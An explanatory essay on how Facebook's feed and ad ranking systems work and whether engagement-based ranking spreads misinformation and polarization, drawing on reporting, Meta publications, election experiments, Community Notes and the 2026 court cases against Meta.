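Candela told Levy that finding the best mix of posts was an "almost unsolvable problem". One reason is that a model trained on past responses has little data for predicting how a user will respond to anything they haven't seen. Always showing known favourites yields no data on what else they might like. The remedy is exploration, which means showing some items whose appeal is uncertain to learn from the response.

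Testing whether a user likes a new topic can lose clicks at first but gain more later. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of football posts and has never seen a post about pottery. There is a one-in-five chance that they would click on half of all pottery posts, and otherwise they would click on none. The best estimate for pottery is therefore 10%, so a system that considers only the next click would always show football instead. Ten trial posts about pottery would get one click on average, where football would get three. But if the user does like pottery, each later pottery post gains 0.2 clicks over football. Allowing for the one-in-five chance, that is 0.04 clicks for each later post, so the trial gains clicks overall, on average, if the user will see more than 50 later posts.

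Levy asked how to train a system when nobody is sure what the optimal mix is. Exploration is a partial answer because it helps when Facebook doesn't know how a user will respond. But the pottery calculation depends on the assumption that more clicks are better. If they aren't, exploration will only help Facebook find more things that people click on and regret, and do so faster.

The word "mix" is also a problem, because the software scores each post independently in the main scoring stage that Lada and colleagues describe. A fifth video in a row is probably worth less to you than the first, however good it is. Facebook handles this afterwards with rules that keep similar types of post apart. The rules are sensible enough, but people chose them rather than deriving them from a model of the ideal feed.

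Exploration would be more useful if Facebook recorded what people valued as well as what they clicked on. Facebook's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) says the company was already asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate posts from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. These ratings can identify posts that people are glad to see but don't click on. But two months later, Schroepfer told Higginbotham that Facebook didn't know which questions to ask users and wasn't sure how to use their answers. Even good answers wouldn't settle what is best for people, who may not know it themselves.

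### Feeds and ads in 2025 and 2026

The models have become far larger. On an October 2025 earnings call, transcribed by Meta (2025), Zuckerberg said "three giant transformers" run Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations. A transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models. Meta (2024) introduced Andromeda, a system that retrieves candidate ads for later models to rank. The central ad model, GEM, learns from histories that can contain tens of thousands of entries per user.

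The quantities these models predict have changed much less. GEM still estimates the chances of a click and of a conversion, such as a purchase, and Meta still uses normalized entropy to check its quality. Engineers limited how far back each event in a user's history could be compared with others, which cut the delay in that part of the model by up to 68%. They accepted the change because normalized entropy stayed the same.

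Meta (2026) describes another ad model, which has around a trillion parameters and has been on Instagram since late 2025. It has to choose an ad in well under a second, so it processes the user's history once per request instead of once for every candidate ad. Meta reports 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click rate among targeted users.

Ranking on the Facebook Feed, as News Feed is now called, still follows the 2021 outline. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from friends, groups and pages you follow. A small model picks about 500 posts, and larger ones make the predictions that go into each post's score. The predictions include whether you will scroll past and how long you will stay on a website after following a link. One input is how often you have quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week. You can press "Show more" or "Show less"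 to temporarily change the scores of similar posts, or switch to a feed that shows the newest posts first. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system that suggests posts from accounts you may not follow.

The biggest change since Levy's visit may be in how Meta uses surveys. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta's older rules guessed this from behaviour with a precision of 48.3%, so viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches the rules picked. Meta trained a small model on the survey answers, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, and precision rose to 63.2%. The small model's prediction now modestly raises or lowers a video's final score.

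In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that a feed can move closer to what people say they value without losing engagement. The test doesn't show what Meta would have done if engagement had fallen, which is the case where the choice of goal matters.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta argue that clicks and likes are too noisy to show whether a recommendation will bring people back, so they survey users on whether they intend to return. These surveys look further ahead than clicks do, but many people intend to return to an app they wish they used less.

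## Fake news and whether ranking does harm

Levy ends with fake news, where the gap between what people respond to and what is good for them is widest. After the November 2016 election, Facebook asked its AI teams to help fight hoaxes. One of their tools was World2Vec, which tags each piece of content with information such as its origin and who has shared it. Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers, is a different tool, from Google. With World2Vec's tags, Facebook could look for the sharing patterns typical of fake news, which a model can learn without interpreting the story's text. For example, a hoax might start on a two-week-old page and spread through the same accounts that shared the last three hoaxes.

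LeCun told Levy that identifying fake news isn't so different from finding the pages people most want to see. The software is similar, since both tasks involve fitting a model to past cases and predicting new ones. But the training data are very different, because users label the pages they want by clicking on them, billions of times a day and for free, whereas somebody has to check a story to label it as false.

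Candela said it was too soon to share figures on how much fake news the software had stopped, so Levy couldn't report whether it worked. He also asked whether an algorithmic approach to solving problems might "inevitably" have unintended and even harmful consequences.

### Candela's phone call

Candela rejected the idea. He thought Facebook had made the world much better, and he told Levy about a friend's father, whom he had met only once. The man was posting pro-Trump stories, and Candela couldn't understand his thinking. Candela's job was to make decisions from data, and he was missing some here. He messaged the man, and they talked by phone the day before Levy's interview. Candela came away looking at things very differently, and said he would never have had the connection without Facebook.

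The story shows that Facebook can put people in touch across a political divide, but not how often this happens. Most people who are baffled by a near-stranger's politics probably don't call him. Levy had also asked about algorithms, whereas Candela was comparing Facebook with a world without it. A feed that showed the newest posts first would have included the father's posts too.

### The argument for harm

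Nobody in Levy's article makes the case against ranking. A simple version has four premises:

1. Ranking favours posts that draw a response.
2. False or inflammatory posts draw more response than other posts.
3. Ranking therefore shows them to more people.
4. Seeing them changes what people believe or do, for the worse.

Facebook's own scoring formula and engagement tests settle the first of these. Zuckerberg conceded much of the second in a public note on content moderation in November 2018. Hao describes a simplified chart in the note that shows engagement rising as a post gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules. She blames the algorithms, whereas Zuckerberg blamed human nature, writing that people engage more with such posts even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. If he was right, people were drawn to such posts before Facebook ranked them, but a system that scores posts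 by predicted response will still promote them.

The chart covers posts that nearly break the rules, whether or not they are false. On false posts, Hao cites a New York University study of partisan publishers' Facebook pages before the 2020 election and the Capitol riot of January 2021. It found that the pages that regularly posted political misinformation got the most engagement. This is suggestive, but posts that Facebook shows to more people also collect more likes, so ranking may have caused some of the engagement. The publishers may also have differed in other ways, such as how devoted their readers were.

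Facebook can also push posts down, so greater reach isn't automatic. In a second chart in Zuckerberg's note, posts near the line get less distribution instead of more. Models would detect this "borderline content" and Facebook would lower its rank. In the earlier example, the election post scored 1.20 and the dog photo 0.90. If a model classifies the election post as borderline and Facebook halves its score to 0.60, the dog photo ranks first. The election post stays on top if the model fails to detect it.

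So a lot depends on how much the models miss. Hao thinks the strategy is "tenuous at best". A model needs thousands or even millions of examples of a new type of content before it can filter it, and one trained to spot Holocaust denial can't immediately spot denial of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Users can also change their wording to get past the filter. World2Vec might help here, since rewording a story doesn't change who shares it.

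Facebook also had to be willing to use the models it built. Hao reports that the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, objected to models that affected conservatives more than liberals. Suppose, for illustration, that each side posts 1,000 stories, of which 100 conservative ones and 40 liberal ones are false. A perfect detector would flag only those 140. To flag equal numbers from each side, it would have to miss 60 false conservative stories or flag 60 true liberal ones. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's team once blocked a medical misinformation detector that had been reducing the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and wouldn't allow its release until it affected conservatives no more than liberals. A spokesperson denied to Hao that the team had a pattern of doing this, but wouldn't comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models.

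The most quoted evidence on reach is a 2016 internal presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. Lee found that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". These tools suggest groups and don't order the News Feed, though they use similar models. The figure is also harder to interpret without a baseline. If recommendations also led to 64% of joins to gardening groups, the tools were promoting groups in general, not extremist ones in particular. Even so, Facebook would have sent people to extremist groups that many of them might never have found.

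A task force that Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, set up in 2017 looked at polarization more broadly. It found that polarization correlated with maximizing engagement, and concluded that reducing polarization would also reduce engagement somewhat. Its proposals included suggesting a wider range of groups. The task force called some of its ideas "antigrowth", and Facebook didn't adopt most of them. In a blog post, Facebook disputed the Journal's account.

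### Whether exposure changes people

Hao's sources say that ranking does harm. A former Facebook AI researcher told her that his team ran "study after study" in which models that maximize engagement increased polarization, and that users became measurably more polarized over time. Facebook hasn't published these studies. Americans were also becoming more polarized for other reasons, so without a comparison group, a change over time is weak evidence that ranking was the cause.

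The best public evidence about Facebook comes from experiments that outside academics ran with Meta's researchers during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, published in Science, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,400 consenting Facebook users and 21,400 consenting Instagram users. For three months, they gave a random share of these users a feed with the newest posts first and left the rest with the normal ranking.

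People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw a little over half as much uncivil content, which fits the argument for harm, but the over two-thirds increase in content from untrustworthy sources is evidence against it. Facebook's ranking at the time seems to have shown people more uncivil posts and fewer from untrustworthy sources, so it's a mistake to treat "false or inflammatory" as a single category. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were or how much they knew about politics.

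In a second Science paper, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their opinions didn't detectably change, though they ended up knowing less about the news.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made 63 emergency changes around the election, and they calculated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24%. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with a normal feed that had unusually little untrustworthy news. This is a good objection to using the experiment as evidence that ranking usually holds back false news. It matters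 less for the finding about attitudes, because the newest-first group saw more untrustworthy content than the other group and still ended up with much the same opinions.

There are other reasons for caution about that finding. Most participants had used a ranked feed for years, and three months without it may not undo any effect it had. Their friends still had ranked feeds, which could affect what the friends posted. A presidential campaign also reaches people through so many channels that one feed may make little difference.

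Two later experiments did find effects, but on X, formerly Twitter. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, then moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warmer for people who saw fewer of these posts and colder for people who saw more. The shift is small, though the team estimated that it equals roughly three years of change in the American population.

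*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week experiment from 2023 with nearly 5,000 US users of X. Switching from a newest-first feed to the ranked one made people's views on some current issues, such as the criminal investigations of Trump, more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. This is probably because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the newest-first feed. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party.

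The asymmetry matters for Facebook because Guess and colleagues only tested turning ranking off, so their design could miss any lasting effects of ranking. The finding on X doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had such effects, since X uses different software and people follow different accounts there. But it's now hard to argue that the order of a feed can't affect political attitudes at all.

Surveys of average American opinion also can't show whether ranking did harm in the worst case, Myanmar. Hao writes that viral fake news and hate speech about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, helped turn a religious conflict there into genocide. A small number of people can commit violence because of what they read, even if average opinion barely changes. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to "incite offline violence", but that doesn't show how much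 ranking the posts contributed beyond hosting them.

### "I don't know"

Hao asked Candela much the same question in early 2021, a month after the Capitol riot. He first said that people would spread lies and hate speech whether or not Facebook used AI. When she asked whether he really believed that algorithms hadn't changed the problem, he said, "I don't know," and then, "Honest to God. I don't know."

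This answer is better than the one given in the phone call. It was a fair summary of the public evidence at the time on whether ranking changes beliefs. It's harder to accept on whether ranking gives inflammatory posts more reach, because Zuckerberg had published his chart more than two years earlier.

Candela had also been well placed to find out. In April 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, he started a team to study how the company's algorithms affected society, which later became part of Responsible AI. In September 2018, three weeks after Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Candela and made AI bias the team's priority. The team built Fairness Flow, a tool for checking whether a model is equally accurate for different groups of people. Nobody asked it to work on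 how ranking spreads misinformation. Candela told Hao this was the job of other teams, but she found none with that mandate. Facebook said the work was spread across teams with the relevant expertise, and denied that it had pursued AI bias to protect its growth.

Candela left Facebook in September 2021 and joined LinkedIn the following February, according to Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a copy of his career profile. He then moved to OpenAI, where in July 2024 he took over Preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that he had left the post to become an intern on healthcare AI, 11 years after he last wrote code for work. By July he was Head of Recruiting, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025).

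According to the Stackforce copy, he has been back in a technical job at OpenAI since February 2026. The copy also gives his current title as "CEO", so it isn't very reliable. It dates his leadership of AML to February 2014, which is some support for Hao's date over Levy's, although people often list an old job under the name it was given later.

### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

In December 2016 Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers and showed the stories they rated false to fewer people. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end this programme in the United States. Its replacement there is Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and Meta publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Meta said that a note, unlike a fact-check, would not reduce a post's distribution, so a false post can keep its place in the ranking after it is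 corrected.

Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, cites Meta's figures of 1.4 million contributors and just over 50,000 notes in the program's first year and a half, or only one note for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many false posts went without one.

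Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme, and that its notes are newer than X's. Both sides could be right if volunteers mostly correct claims that fact-checkers ignore. People with differing views must also agree on a note, so notes are hardest to get on the most divisive claims, where a correction often matters most.

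Fact-checkers still work for Meta in other countries, but Meta may soon replace them. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there, with no timeline for doing so. The next day the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, asked it not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because notes often rely on fact-checks. Before any expansion, the board also wanted an analysis of the risks in each country and data on how notes had performed in the US.

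### The court cases of 2026

American courts have meanwhile considered harm to children and teenagers. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties after finding that it had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. In August a judge added $567 million, most of it for treatment, according to Ortutay and Yu's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. It is also appealing a Los Angeles jury's verdict that it was to blame for social media addiction, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

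PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that later in August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end a trial over teenage addiction and settle the claims of 47 states. The settlement did not establish that the states were right. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* reports that the year's largest verdict, for $25 billion in October, was about misleading consumers on privacy, so it has no bearing on ranking.

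The New Mexico jury found harm, but its verdict covers far more than the order of posts in a feed. The former researcher spoke to Hao more directly about ranking. He told her that users who posted or engaged with melancholy content could easily end up seeing more and more of it, which risked harming their mental health. His team proposed that the ranking models stop optimizing only for engagement for these users. He remembers a lot of hesitation among Facebook's leaders about anything that reduced engagement. A Facebook spokesperson told Hao that she could find no documentation of the proposal.
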